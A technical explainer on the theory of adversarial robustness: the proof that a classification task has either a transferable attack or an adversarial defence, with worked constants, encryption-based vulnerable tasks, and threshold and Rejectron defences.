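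Lipton and Young used mixed strategies to prove something close to a transferable attack. Their result concerns a fixed yes-or-no function of n-bit inputs and circuits 27n times smaller than the smallest one that computes it perfectly. Each of these small circuits must err on some input, but that input may differ from circuit to circuit. Lipton and Young prove that, for large enough n, there is a single list of inputs on which every circuit of that size errs at least one time in six. Without such a list, a majority vote of relatively few small circuits would be right on every input while being smaller than the smallest perfect circuit, which is impossible. In the example with 100 models, a perfect vote needs only three of them, so no such contradiction arises.

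This list is still not a transferable attack, because nothing makes its inputs resemble natural ones. The function also need not be learnable.

### What the theorem leaves open

Gluch and colleagues apply the theorem to the conjecture by setting up a game in which each party can choose any circuit within its size limit. There are finitely many such circuits, so the game has a value, but that alone does not produce an attack or a defence that meets the definitions.

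One obstacle is that the best mixture of attacks may be too large for the attacker to use. The number of circuits grows exponentially with the size limit, and Lipton and Young point out that in games this large, the best mixed strategies are generally too large even to write down. An attacker who uses a mixture needs a circuit that contains every attack in it, so a mixture of a billion attacks of a thousand gates each would take about a trillion gates, far too many for an attacker whose circuit size is supposed to be limited. The proof for classification instead uses much smaller mixtures that are almost as good, but this introduces the quadratic gap.

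The other obstacle affects only defenders. In the min-max theorem, the defender announces its probabilities and keeps the draw secret, but in an adversarial defence it has to publish the model. With 100 models, the even mixture limits the attacker to winning 1 per cent of the time while the draw is secret, but once the defender publishes the model it has drawn, the attacker wins every time. The definitions allow a defender to publish a randomised model, which could make a fresh draw for every input, but that model would have to contain the whole mixture, and its size is limited too.

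Attackers do not face this second obstacle, since they publish only their inputs. If the game favours the attacker, a good mixture of attacks is itself a transferable attack, provided the mixture is small enough. If the game favours the defender, the defender still has to turn its mixture into a defence. For classification, the private cross-check makes this possible. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model and uses the secret draw from its mixture only to set flags.

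## How is the conjecture proved for classification?

For classification tasks, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove the dichotomy with a single game between small attackers and small defenders. If the attackers win, a mixture of them is a transferable attack. If the defenders win, a mixture of them takes the private role in the cross-check, which gives an adversarial defence. In both cases the mixture's size is about the square of one member's size, which causes the quadratic gap.

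### The lemma

The result, Lemma 18 of their paper, covers tasks with two possible answers and batches of one input. It assumes that a circuit of size S_L = √S/(4 log S) can learn the task to error ε with failure probability δ. The published models must be deterministic, and S_E is the number of gates needed to evaluate one. Inputs and models must also be short enough for the small parties to read, so one labelled example must fit in a circuit of size 4S_L, and the description of a model must fit in a circuit of size 3S_L.

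One then chooses the bounds e_A and g_A for the attack, along with two numbers κ and α between 0 and 1 that do the bookkeeping in the proof. The task has at least one of the following:

- a transferable attack of size O(S), meaning at most a constant times S, that makes every defender of size 4S_L err with probability at least e_A and changes its flag rate by less than g_A
- an adversarial defence of size O(S + S_E) against attackers of size 3S_L, with

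g_D = ½ακg_A and e_D = 2 + ε + δ − κ[(2 − α)(1 − e_A) − αg_A].

The constants must make e_D less than 1, since an error bound of 100 per cent excludes nothing.

The attack fools defenders four times as large as a circuit that can learn the task, even though defenders of that size have the resources to train an accurate model. The defence withstands attackers three times as large as that circuit.

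Whatever the constants, e_D is at least 2e_A, so there is always a gap between the error that a single attack must cause and the error that a defence may allow. Suppose that attackers can push each model to 15 per cent error undetected, but that no single attack can push all of them to even 10 per cent. If e_A is 10 per cent, this task still has a defence in the lemma's sense, because the defence only has to keep errors below e_D, which is at least 20 per cent.

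Corollary 19 sets the parameters from a single number ε below 1/25, with e_A = 10ε, g_A = δ = ε, κ = 1 − ε and ακ = ε. With ε = 0.01, the alternatives are an attack that causes at least 10 per cent errors with a flag gap below 0.01, and a defence against which every attacker either causes less than 25 per cent errors or produces a flag gap of at least 0.00005. All worked numbers below use these values.

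### The game

The attackers in the game are all circuits of size 4S_L that draw samples and output one input. The defenders are all circuits of size 4S_L that receive an input, draw samples of their own, and return an answer and a flag. No one publishes a model. When attacker A meets defender B, the defender scores

Pr[B answers A's input correctly] / (1 − e_A) + σ · (B's flag rate on A's inputs − B's natural flag rate) / g_A.

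The defender chooses the sign σ (+1 or −1) together with its circuit. With σ = −1, the defender earns credit for flagging attacks less often than natural inputs.

The two denominators put accuracy and detection on one scale. Answering correctly with probability 1 − e_A adds 1 to the score, and so does a flag gap of g_A. In the example, one percentage point of flag gap therefore counts as much as 90 percentage points of accuracy. A defender that never flags anything and answers correctly 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. A defender that answers by coin toss but flags attacks half a percentage point more often than natural inputs scores 0.5/0.9 + 0.005/0.01, which is also about 1.06.

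There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so the game has a value v by the min-max theorem. The proof compares v with (1 + κ)/2, which is 0.995 in the example. If v is lower, some mixture of attackers keeps every defender's score below 0.995. Otherwise, some mixture of defenders scores at least 0.995 against every attacker. These mixtures may be far too large to use, so the proof replaces them with smaller ones that do worse by at most (1 − κ)/2 = 0.005. In the first case, the smaller mixture of attackers still keeps every defender's score below 1. In the second, the smaller mixture of defenders still scores at least κ = 0.99 against every attacker.

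### Why a small mixture is enough

Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that a short list of options, each played equally often, does almost as well as the best mixture. If the opponent has N options, a list of k options comes within a fraction η of the best result as soon as

k ≥ ln N / (2η²),

where η is measured relative to the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Ingo Althöfer found the same theorem independently. Lipton (2009), in *when min max is wrong*, recalls that he and Young had no interest in game theory at the time. They were working on a problem in complexity theory and needed strategies short enough to write down.

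The proof draws a list of k options at random from the best mixture, however large that mixture is. Against any one of the opponent's N options, the list's average result is usually close to the mixture's. The list fails against that option if its average is worse by η or more, which happens with probability at most e^(−2kη²). If k is larger than ln N/(2η²), this probability is below 1/N, so on average the list fails against fewer than one of the N options. The number of failures is a whole number, so some list must have none.

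Because k depends on the logarithm of N, it grows slowly. With η = 0.1, about 1,040 options are enough when the opponent has a billion, and about 2,070 when the opponent has a billion billion.

Each gate in a circuit of s gates takes its two inputs from at most s places and computes one of the 16 functions of two bits. The number of circuits, N, is therefore at most (16s²)^s, and ln N is at most s(2 ln s + ln 16). The mixture needs a number of circuits proportional to s log s, each with s gates, for a total of about s² log s gates. Selecting which circuit to run multiplies this by at most another logarithmic factor. With s = 4S_L = √S/log S, the logarithms cancel and the total is at most a constant times S.

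So one factor of s is the size of each circuit in the mixture, and the other comes from the number of circuits needed, which depends on the size of the opponents. Up to logarithmic factors, the size of a mixture of attackers is the size of one attacker times the size of one defender, which is s² because both have size s in the game.

But the constant in O(S) is enormous. In the example, payoffs can differ by about 201 points because detection is weighted so heavily, and the mixture has to be accurate to 0.005 points. This makes η about 0.000025 and k about 800 million times ln N. If the small parties have a million gates each, the formula gives a mixture of about 2.5 × 10²² gates, whereas the square of a million is 10¹². A better argument might need far fewer circuits, and the constant doesn't affect the exponent because it doesn't grow with S. But for circuits of any realistic size, this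 proof requires a gap much larger than quadratic.

### If the attackers win

Suppose v is below 0.995. Then the attackers have a small mixture, A*, against which every defender scores below 1 point. Take any defender of size 4S_L and let σ be the sign of its flag gap, so that both parts of its score are nonnegative. The parts sum to less than 1, so each is less than 1. The defender therefore answers correctly with probability below 1 − e_A, and its flag rates differ by less than g_A. These are the two conditions for a transferable attack, and A* meets them without access to any model.

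The bound on the sum is slightly stronger than the two separate bounds. Any defender could replace its answers with coin tosses and keep its flags. The coin tosses alone would earn 0.5/0.9, or 0.56 points, which leaves less than 0.45 for the flags. In the example, the flag rates therefore differ by less than 0.45 percentage points, whereas the corollary only guarantees a difference of less than one.

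### If the defenders win

Now suppose v is at least 0.995. The defenders then have a small mixture, B*, that scores at least 0.99 against every attacker of size 4S_L. The defence is the private cross-check, with a draw from B* as the private defender:

1. It runs the learner and publishes the resulting model f, along with the general wording of the distinguishing rule.
2. It secretly draws one member of B*, with the samples that member needs, and tosses a coin.
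3. On heads, it flags the inputs that this member flags (or, if the member's σ is −1, the ones it does not flag). On tails, it flags the inputs on which the member's answer differs from f's.

The coin keeps the two checks from cancelling each other out. If the rule flagged every input that set off either check, an attacker might set off one check more often than natural inputs do and the other less often, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Because the coin is part of the private string, a gap between the attacker's flag rate and the natural rate under heads counts at half its size, whatever happens under tails.

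It remains to show that every attacker of size 3S_L either causes few errors or produces a flag gap. The argument starts with natural inputs. One attacker in the game reads a sample and forwards its input. This attacker causes no flag gap, so B* can reach 0.99 points against it only by answering correctly with probability at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The private defender thus errs on at most 10.9 per cent of natural inputs. The published model f errs on at most ε + δ = 2 per cent, allowing for the chance that training fails. If two answers to the same input differ, at least one is wrong, so the private defender and f disagree on at most 12.9 per cent of natural inputs.

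This step requires each input to have only one correct answer, because in a generative task two good models may disagree on every natural input. The rest of the argument does not require unique answers. It also does not seem to require that there be only two possible answers, although Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss state the lemma for that case.

### Why seeing the model does not help

An attacker facing the defence has studied f, whereas the attackers in the game have seen no model. The proof covers this case by using the fact that an attacker can train its own model. Let A be any attacker of size 3S_L. A larger circuit can run the learner on its own samples to obtain a model f′, give f′ to A as though a defender had published it, and send whatever input A produces. The learner takes up S_L gates, so the new circuit has size 4S_L and is one of the attackers in the game. The wording of the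 rule is always the same, so it can be built into the circuit.

The resulting input is tailored to f′ and may not fool f. But the private defender's draw and samples are independent of the training of f, so on average an input tailored to f is no more likely to fool the defender or escape its flag than one tailored to f′. B* therefore scores at least 0.99 points against A's real inputs too.

Those points can come from flags or from correct answers. If the flags contribute at least ακ = 0.01 points, the private defender's flag rates differ by at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The coin halves this difference to 0.00005, the gap the corollary requires. If the flags contribute less than 0.01 points, correct answers contribute at least 0.98 points, and the private defender answers A's inputs correctly with probability at least 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882.

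In the second case, the comparison between the two answers limits how often A can cause disagreement. If the disagreement rate on A's inputs exceeded the rate on natural inputs by 0.0001 or more, the tails check would again produce an average gap of at least 0.00005. To avoid this, A must cause disagreement on less than 12.91 per cent of its inputs. Since f can be wrong only where the private defender is also wrong or where the two disagree, its error is below 11.8 + 12.91 = 24.71 per cent.

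| | Natural inputs | Inputs from an attacker who avoids both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the private defender | at most 10.9% | at most 11.8% |
| Disagreement between the private defender and f | at most 12.9% | below 12.91% |
| Error of f | at most 2% | below 24.71% |

The corollary rounds the last figure up to 25ε. Most of it comes from the private defender's error of about 10 per cent, which is counted twice, once in the disagreement on natural inputs and once in the defender's mistakes on the attack. This is why e_D can never be less than 2e_A.

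### How strong is the defence?

A flag gap of 0.00005 is very hard to notice. The share of N inputs that get flagged varies by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√N. A gap of D is twice that maximum when N = 1/D². With D = 0.00005, the defender needs 400 million inputs from the same attacker, and it must also know the natural flag rate to the same precision. Fewer inputs are enough if natural inputs are rarely flagged, but the lemma doesn't limit how often the private defender flags them.

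The proof supports a better guarantee than this, because α plays no part in the game or in the construction of the defence. It appears only in the final calculation, so the same defence satisfies the lemma for every α at once. If the other numbers stay as they are and α varies, the bounds combine into

error of f ≤ 0.238 + 182 · D,

where D is the average flag gap that the attacker produces. An attacker who causes more errors must therefore also accept a larger gap.

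| Errors the attacker causes | Smallest possible flag gap | Inputs needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.034 percentage points | 8.6 million |
| 50% | 0.14 percentage points | 480,000 |
| 100% | 0.42 percentage points | 57,000 |

Even in the last row, the defence is weak by practical standards. An attacker might fool the model every time while the defender flags its inputs only 0.42 percentage points more often than natural ones, so the defender learns almost nothing from the flag on any single input. The gaps are also averages over the private string, so a defender whose coin flip selected the less useful check may see no difference however long it watches.

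Much of the weakness comes from the corollary's choice of g_A, which requires an attack to change flag rates by less than one percentage point. Fewer tasks have such an attack, so the defence must cover more tasks and its guarantee is weaker. With g_A = 0.1 and everything else the same, an attacker who fools the model every time must cause a flag gap of at least 3.8 percentage points, which a defender could notice after about 700 inputs. The constant in O(S) also shrinks by a factor of about 90, but a transferable attack may then change flag rates by up to ten percentage points.

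The defence is informative only for tasks that the learner can master to an error ε of less than 2 per cent. The corollary allows any ε below 1/25, but above 1/50 its bound of 25ε on the error on an attacker's inputs exceeds 50 per cent, which random guessing between two answers would also achieve.

### Comparison with the theorem of 2025

The earlier theorem of Gluch and colleagues included watermarks as a third alternative. In its game, parties who produce a model together with hidden test inputs play against defenders who hold that model. If the defenders win, a similar comparison between two answers gives a defence. If they lose, the hidden inputs fool every defender whose size is well below √S/log S. Those inputs are a watermark if some defender as large as the trainer could answer them correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

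This last distinction no longer matters at a quadratic gap. The hidden inputs fool small defenders who hold the model, and a defender without the model does no better. The trainer can therefore withhold the model and send only the inputs, which makes them a transferable attack on defenders of that size. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss point out that the older theorem therefore already implies a dichotomy, and their own proof adds much better constants.

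They compare the two results at attack errors of 21 and 10 per cent. The comparison at 21 per cent uses the constants of 2025, and for the one at 10 per cent they adjust the older proof to match their corollary. In the table, g is a flag gap that one may choose freely, up to 8 percentage points in the first row and 56 in the third.

| | Attack: errors at least | Attack: flag gap below | Defence: errors below | Defence: or flag gap at least |
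|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluch and colleagues, original constants | 21% | 58 points | 92% + g | g |
| Lemma 18 | 21% | 2 points | 54% | 0.1 points |
| Gluch and colleagues, adjusted constants | 10% | 80 points | 44% + g | g |
| Lemma 18 | 10% | 1 point | 25% | 0.005 points |

The largest improvement is in the attack. The older attack alternative allows a flag gap of 58 or 80 points, which makes it a very weak condition. Even the mixed attack on the easily defended task with the leading bit satisfies it. That attack causes 10 per cent errors with a gap of 20 points, and it does not qualify under the new constants.

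The comparison of the defences is less one-sided than Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss make it look. Their version of the last column gives the older theorem tiny gaps, 0.0005 and 0.000005, and marks the new values as better. But the older defence works for every g. With g at 6 points, it guarantees that any attacker who causes 50 per cent errors also produces a gap of at least 6 points, while the new defence guarantees 0.14. The older defence can guarantee this because it only has to exist on tasks that lack even a very weak attack. With g_A set to the same 80 points in Lemma 18, the new defence also guarantees about 6 points at 50 per cent error. The lemma's real advance is letting one choose e_A and g_A separately. In the older proof, a single threshold fixes both, and whatever its value, either the attack or the defence is weak.

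### Knowing that one exists without knowing which

The proof does not determine which side wins the game for a given task. Computing v directly is infeasible for circuits of any sizeable size, because the payoff table has a row for every attacker and a column for every defender. Estimating v may also be hard. In *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that approximating the value of a large game in which a small circuit computes each payoff is complete for a complexity class that includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In the game between attackers and defenders, even a single payoff is an average over every possible draw of the task and the samples.

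The winning mixture is equally hard to find. Lipton and Young's random draw starts from the best mixture, which nobody has, so it shows only that a good short list exists.

This weakens a rule of thumb that Gluch and colleagues drew from the 2025 theorem. They suggest that if an attacker has a computing budget of T, a defender with a budget of about T² can construct a defence if one exists, so a defender who fails with that budget has evidence that the task has a transferable attack. But T² is the size of the finished defence, up to a very large constant, and does not include the computation needed to search for it among exponentially many circuits. A defender who fails with a budget of T² may have missed a defence that exists.

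## Which tasks are known to be defensible, and which have a transferable attack?

The proof of the dichotomy doesn't show whether a given task has a defence or a transferable attack, so researchers have classified individual tasks by constructing one or the other. Most of the vulnerable tasks encrypt part of the input. In the defensible tasks, a defender with enough samples can work out where its model might be wrong.

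### A task built from public-key encryption

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Encryption is randomised, so each message has many possible ciphertexts (encrypted forms). If each message had only one, anyone could tell whether a ciphertext encrypted 0 or 1 by encrypting both and comparing the results.

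Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss build a classification task from any such scheme. The draw at the start of the game picks a pair of keys, and every natural input has three parts:

x = (public key, y, encryption of y),

where y is a random bit and also the correct answer. For inputs that don't occur naturally, the correct answer is still the bit inside the ciphertext, whatever the visible bit is. (If the public key is the wrong one, the correct answer is 0.)

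The task is very easy to learn. A model that repeats the visible bit never errs on natural inputs and needs no training data.

The attacker draws one sample to obtain the public key, picks two independent random bits y and y′, and sends

(public key, y′, encryption of y).

The correct answer is y, and the visible bit no longer carries any information about it.

The strength of the attack depends on a single number. Take any circuit of the defender's size and compare how often it outputs 1 on encryptions of 1 and on encryptions of 0. Let a be the largest difference that any such circuit achieves. If the scheme is secure, a is negligible for circuits of polynomial size, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. Then:

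- **Transferability:** The defender has to guess y from the ciphertext and succeeds with probability at most ½ + a/2. Its error is therefore at least ½ − a/2.
- **Indistinguishability:** Half the time, y′ happens to equal y and the input looks exactly like a natural one. Otherwise, it differs from a natural input only in the bit inside the ciphertext. The defender's flag rates therefore differ by at most a/2.

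The defender's own samples do not help, because it could have produced them itself with the public key.

A transferable attack has to fool every defender, including those that are useless on natural inputs, so the attacker cannot show the wrong bit every time. If it did, a defender that always answers the opposite of the visible bit would always be right. But against accurate defenders, always showing the wrong bit does far more damage. A defender with error ε on natural inputs nearly always repeats the visible bit there. Since it cannot tell the altered inputs from natural ones, it repeats the visible bit on those too, and errs on at least 1 − ε − a of them. So on this task an attacker can make every accurate model of polynomial size fail almost every time.

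The attacker also needs very little computation because it only encrypts one bit, while the defenders can be any polynomial size. But in the general dichotomy, the attacker's size is about the square of the defenders' size.

All of this assumes that secure public-key encryption exists, which nobody has proved. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss suggest a scheme by Oded Regev, adjusted so that decryption never fails. Its security depends on problems about unstructured lattices being hard, so the quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, that attack works on certain structured lattices, and other findings published with it strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured ones.

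### Adding an attack to any task

A similar construction gives every classification task with two possible answers a vulnerable version. Suppose the original task is to tell photographs of cats (0) from photographs of dogs (1), with correct answer h(x) for photograph x. In the new version, every natural input is

x′ = (public key, x, encryption of 0),

and the correct answer is h(x) if the ciphertext contains 0 and the opposite of h(x) if it contains 1. Natural ciphertexts always contain 0, so the answers to natural inputs stay the same, and the new task is learnable exactly when the old one is.

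The attacker takes a natural input, leaves the photograph unchanged, and replaces the ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit. Even a defender that recognises every cat and dog has to guess the encrypted bit, so its error is again at least ½ − a/2, and its flag rates again differ by at most a/2.

The construction proves that vulnerability has little to do with how hard the original task is, but it also makes the examples look artificial. No natural input contains an encrypted 1, so the correct answers to half of the attacker's inputs are set only by how we define the task. We could instead define the task so that the ciphertext never matters. The natural inputs and their answers would be the same, so no amount of training data would distinguish the two tasks, yet the second would be as easy to defend as the original photograph task.

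The examples are therefore weak evidence about real tasks, where correct answers usually come from human judgement or facts about the world and rarely depend on a secret key. The indistinguishability half of the attack may be more realistic. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite Ball and colleagues (2025), who showed that concrete language models can have adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

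### Encrypted points on a circle

The first task with a proven transferable attack was more complicated. Gluch and colleagues built it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone turn an encryption of x into an encryption of C(x), for any computation C, without decrypting x.

The underlying task has 2ⁿ points evenly spaced on a circle. A secret line through the centre divides them into two halves, labelled +1 and −1. A learner with K labelled points can locate the line well enough to have an error of about 1/K. Half of the natural inputs are unencrypted points with unencrypted labels. The other half are encrypted points, for which any encryption of the correct label is a valid answer. A learner can find the line from the unencrypted points and then run its classifier on the encrypted ones.

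For a small ε, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker draws a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, which locates the line to within about ε.
2. It picks random points close to its estimate of the line, within a band whose width is proportional to ε, and encrypts them.
3. It sends a batch in which about half the inputs are these encrypted points and the rest are unencrypted random points.

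A defender of size 1/ε² can read at most about 1/ε² samples, so it misplaces the line by at least roughly ε². This hardly matters on natural inputs, but the attacker's encrypted points all lie in a band of width about ε around the line, so the defender misclassifies a fraction of about ε²/ε = ε of them. Because the points are encrypted, the defender cannot detect that they are unusually close to the line.

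The attack needs both encrypted and unencrypted inputs. If all inputs were encrypted, the attacker could learn a classifier only in encrypted form and would not know where the line was. If none were encrypted, the defender would notice that the attacker's inputs cluster around the line.

In the formal theorem, the attacker has size 1,000/ε^1.3 and the defenders have size up to 1/(100ε²). With probability at least 90 per cent, the defender's error on a batch of 16/ε inputs exceeds 2ε. This attack is much weaker than the one on the public-key task, because it guarantees only slightly more than 32 errors per batch. The attacker is smaller than the largest defenders only if ε is below about 0.00000007, and a batch then contains more than 200 million inputs.

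One constant in the proof is also wrong. Gluch and colleagues state that a learner with K samples has at most a 3 per cent chance of getting an error below 1/(2K). But a learner that places the line in the middle of the range consistent with its samples succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. The 3 per cent figure is correct for an error below about 0.015/K. The error still can't shrink faster than 1/K, so the mistake changes the constants in the theorem but not the exponents.

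The circle task isn't a classification task, because each label has many encryptions and all of them are valid answers. Requiring an unencrypted label would make the task unlearnable, since nobody without the secret key could determine an encrypted point's label. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which is about classification, therefore doesn't cover this example. The public-key task of 2026 provides a classification example.

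It also needs a weaker assumption. Fully homomorphic encryption can be used to construct collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Earlier work showed that no one can build such functions from public-key encryption by using the scheme as a black box, that is, by running it without using any details of how it works. Hence no black-box construction turns public-key encryption into fully homomorphic encryption either.

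In one respect, though, the circle task is the more convincing example, because every input the attacker sends could also occur naturally, and its correct answer follows from the same line as all the others. The attacker only makes difficult inputs more common, so nobody has to stipulate answers for inputs that never occur naturally.

### Do transferable attacks need cryptography?

Both kinds of vulnerable task rely on encryption, and Gluch and colleagues prove that something similar is necessary when the attacker is no larger than the defenders. They show that any transferable attack by such an attacker yields an EFID pair, meaning two distributions that are efficient to sample, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable.

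One distribution is a batch of natural inputs and the other is the attacker's batch. Both are easy to sample, because the attacker's circuit is small. By the definition of the attack, circuits of the defenders' size cannot distinguish them. They are still statistically far apart, because a test that uses the correct answers can usually distinguish them. The test trains a model f, compares its answers on the batch with the correct ones, and labels the batch "natural" if the error is at most 2ε. It is usually right because f does well on natural inputs and the attack works on f as it does on every other model of the defenders' size. The defender cannot run the test, because it doesn't know the correct answers, but the test only has to exist, since statistical distance does not depend on what anyone can compute.

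If training succeeds with probability p and the attack with probability c, the distance between the distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

½ (p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)),

where q is the batch size. For the circle task, with p = c = 0.9 and q = 16/ε, this is about 0.4.

Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that, in standard cryptography, EFID pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient circuit can tell from a truly random string, and much of cryptography can be built from it. Goldreich's result does not directly apply to the pairs obtained from transferable attacks, because a generator has to work from random bits alone, whereas both the natural batch and the attacker's batch depend on samples from the task. If the samples are photographs, for example, the definitions do not guarantee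 that a small circuit could produce them. Gluch and colleagues therefore leave open whether a transferable attack implies a pseudorandom generator.

The limit on the attacker's size also matters, because an attacker with more resources than the defenders does not need cryptography. As an example of a watermark, Gluch and colleagues describe a task in which d of the numbers from 1 to 100d² are marked at random. The correct answer is 1 for marked numbers and 0 for all others. With d = 1,000, 1,000 of the 100 million numbers are marked, and a model that always answers 0 errs on only one natural input in 100,000.

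This task also has a transferable attack. An attacker with 500,000 samples almost certainly finds a marked number. It sends that number half the time and a natural input otherwise. A defender with 1,000 samples has about a 1 per cent chance of having seen any marked number, and if it hasn't, it can't tell a marked number from any other. However much the defender computes, it errs on about half of the attacker's inputs, and the rates at which it flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs differ by less than one percentage point. The attack works because the attacker has 500 times as much data, and it needs no unproven assumption.

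The theorem on EFID pairs therefore implies nothing about the cryptographic difficulty of tasks that are vulnerable only at a quadratic gap. EFID pairs exist unconditionally if the sampler can be much larger than the circuits it must fool. A counting argument like Lipton and Young's shows that a sampler with a long enough built-in list of random strings can fool every circuit below a given size, even though the list contains only a tiny fraction of all strings.

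### Defending the number task

The simplest example of a defensible task is the number task, in which the correct answer is 1 for numbers of at least k and 0 for smaller ones. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give a defence that works against attackers of any size.

The defender draws labelled samples and notes the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Suppose these are 499,200 and 500,900, and the true threshold k is 500,000. The defender publishes a model that answers 1 from 499,201 upwards and keeps the samples private. Its distinguishing rule flags a new input if both labels are consistent with the samples. The rule doesn't flag 300,000, which can't have the label 1 because a larger number is labelled 0. It does flag 499,700, since either label is possible there.

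The model is wrong on the 799 numbers from 499,201 to 499,999, and the rule flags all of them. In general, when the model mislabels an input, both its label and the true one fit the samples, so the rule flags every error, whatever inputs the attacker sends. Unlike the private cross-check, this defence would work even if the attacker knew the private samples.

The cost is that the defender also flags some natural inputs. If the numbers run up to 2²⁰, or about a million, the defender in this example flags 0.16 per cent of them. More generally, a number of samples proportional to (log 1/ε + log 1/δ)/ε gives a model with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and on average the rule flags at most 2ε + δ of natural inputs. An attacker who causes errors at a rate of τ is flagged at a rate of at least τ, so the gap in flag rates is at least

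τ − 2ε − δ.

With ε = δ = 0.01, this is far better than the defence from the general proof with ε = 0.01:

| Errors the attacker causes | Smallest flag gap, number task | Inputs needed to notice it | Smallest flag gap, general proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 points | 14 | 0.034 points |
| 50% | 47 points | 5 | 0.14 points |
| 100% | 97 points | 2 | 0.42 points |

The same flagging rule works whenever the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class and the defender can check whether some rule in that class fits a set of labelled examples. It is useful only if it flags few natural inputs. In the task with 1,000 marked numbers, a defender that has found only a few of them must treat almost any unseen number as possibly marked. Both labels then fit nearly every natural input, so the defender flags nearly everything and learns nothing from the flags.

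### Tasks with bounded VC dimension

A defender can flag fewer natural inputs by considering a whole batch at once. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives such a method for classes with bounded VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number d such that rules in the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. For the number task it is 1, because no choice of k gives the label 1 to a number and 0 to a larger one. It is 2 for the unencrypted circle task and d for the task with d marked numbers. The VC dimension matters because, with unlimited computation, a number of samples proportional to d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to learn any rule in the class to error ε.

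In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything, including the true rule and the training data, then replaces as many of n natural test inputs as it likes. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject. Their algorithm, called Rejectron, makes this decision in three steps:

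1. It looks for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, not counting inputs it has already rejected.
2. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which c and h disagree, and searches again.
3. If there is no such rule, it stops and answers the remaining inputs with h.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that h answers incorrectly make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. If they made up more, the true rule would have been a suitable c, since it agrees with h on the training data, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few natural inputs, because it never rejects a training example and natural inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

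With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors on the attacker's batch and the rejections among the original natural inputs are both at most

ε\* = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 5.4 per cent with 10,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and about 1 per cent with 400,000 of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, so a learner may need on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs to keep errors and rejections below ε. Ordinary learning needs only about d/ε examples.

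The batch is necessary because an attacker can find one error and send it repeatedly, and each copy looks unremarkable by itself. In the task with marked numbers, a rule in the class can mark at most 1,000 numbers, so any two rules agree on almost all of a large natural batch, and Rejectron rejects nothing. But if an attacker fills half the batch with copies of one marked number, a rule that marks this number disagrees with h on half the batch, and Rejectron rejects all the copies.

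A rejection does not prove that there is an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. It would later have received a cluster of unfamiliar scans from patients with COVID-19. Rejecting them would have been useful, even though nobody had chosen them to fool the system.

Gluch and colleagues turn Rejectron into an adversarial defence under their 2025 definition. The defender publishes h, runs Rejectron on the attacker's batch and flags the whole batch if more than a 2ε/3 fraction of it is rejected. A natural batch passes with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that an attacker of any size causes an error above 2ε without a flag is at most ε. These guarantees are much stronger than those in their general theorem. However, the proof uses batches of size d log²(d)/ε³, which is tens of millions of inputs for d = 10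 and ε = 0.01.

The Rejectron defence does not fit the 2026 definition because it has to compare all the inputs in a batch, and the definition requires a rule that judges each input separately.

The informal version of the result, that every task with bounded VC dimension has a defence of polynomial size, cannot be right if public-key encryption is secure. A class with 2^m rules has a VC dimension of at most m, because labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different rules. The public-key task has one rule for each pair of keys, so its VC dimension is at most the combined length of the keys in bits, which is polynomial, as the formal version requires. Yet the task has a transferable attack against every defender of polynomial size.

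The proof avoids this contradiction with an assumption, stated only at its end, that a polynomial-size circuit can find the rule in the class that best fits any set of labelled examples. In the number task, finding that rule takes a single pass through the samples. In the public-key task, the defender would have to find a secret key that fits the data, and so break the encryption. The VC dimension limits how much data a defender needs, but not how much computation. A defender with unlimited computing power could recover the secret key from the public one, decrypt every ciphertext and answer all of the attacker's inputs correctly.

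## Does the conjecture hold when a question has many valid answers?

The dichotomy can fail for generative tasks. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct learnable tasks that have neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in size between the parties is slightly less than quadratic (Corollary 9). On these tasks, a small attacker can fool every published model that takes little compute to run. But no attacker can fool every defender, because a defender who waits for the attacker's input and then computes a little further can always answer it.

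### Active defences

In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes a model before the attacker moves and has to answer with that model. An active defence has two phases. In the training phase, the defender publishes a model and a distinguishing rule as before, and may keep some information private. The inference phase begins once the attacker has sent its inputs. The defender flags them with the published rule but may compute new answers using extra computation, the private information or fresh samples.

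The published model and the new answers must both be accurate on natural inputs. Every attacker within the size bound must either cause few errors in the new answers or change the flag rate.

| | Before the attacker moves | After the attacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial defence | The defender trains and publishes a model and a rule | It only runs them |
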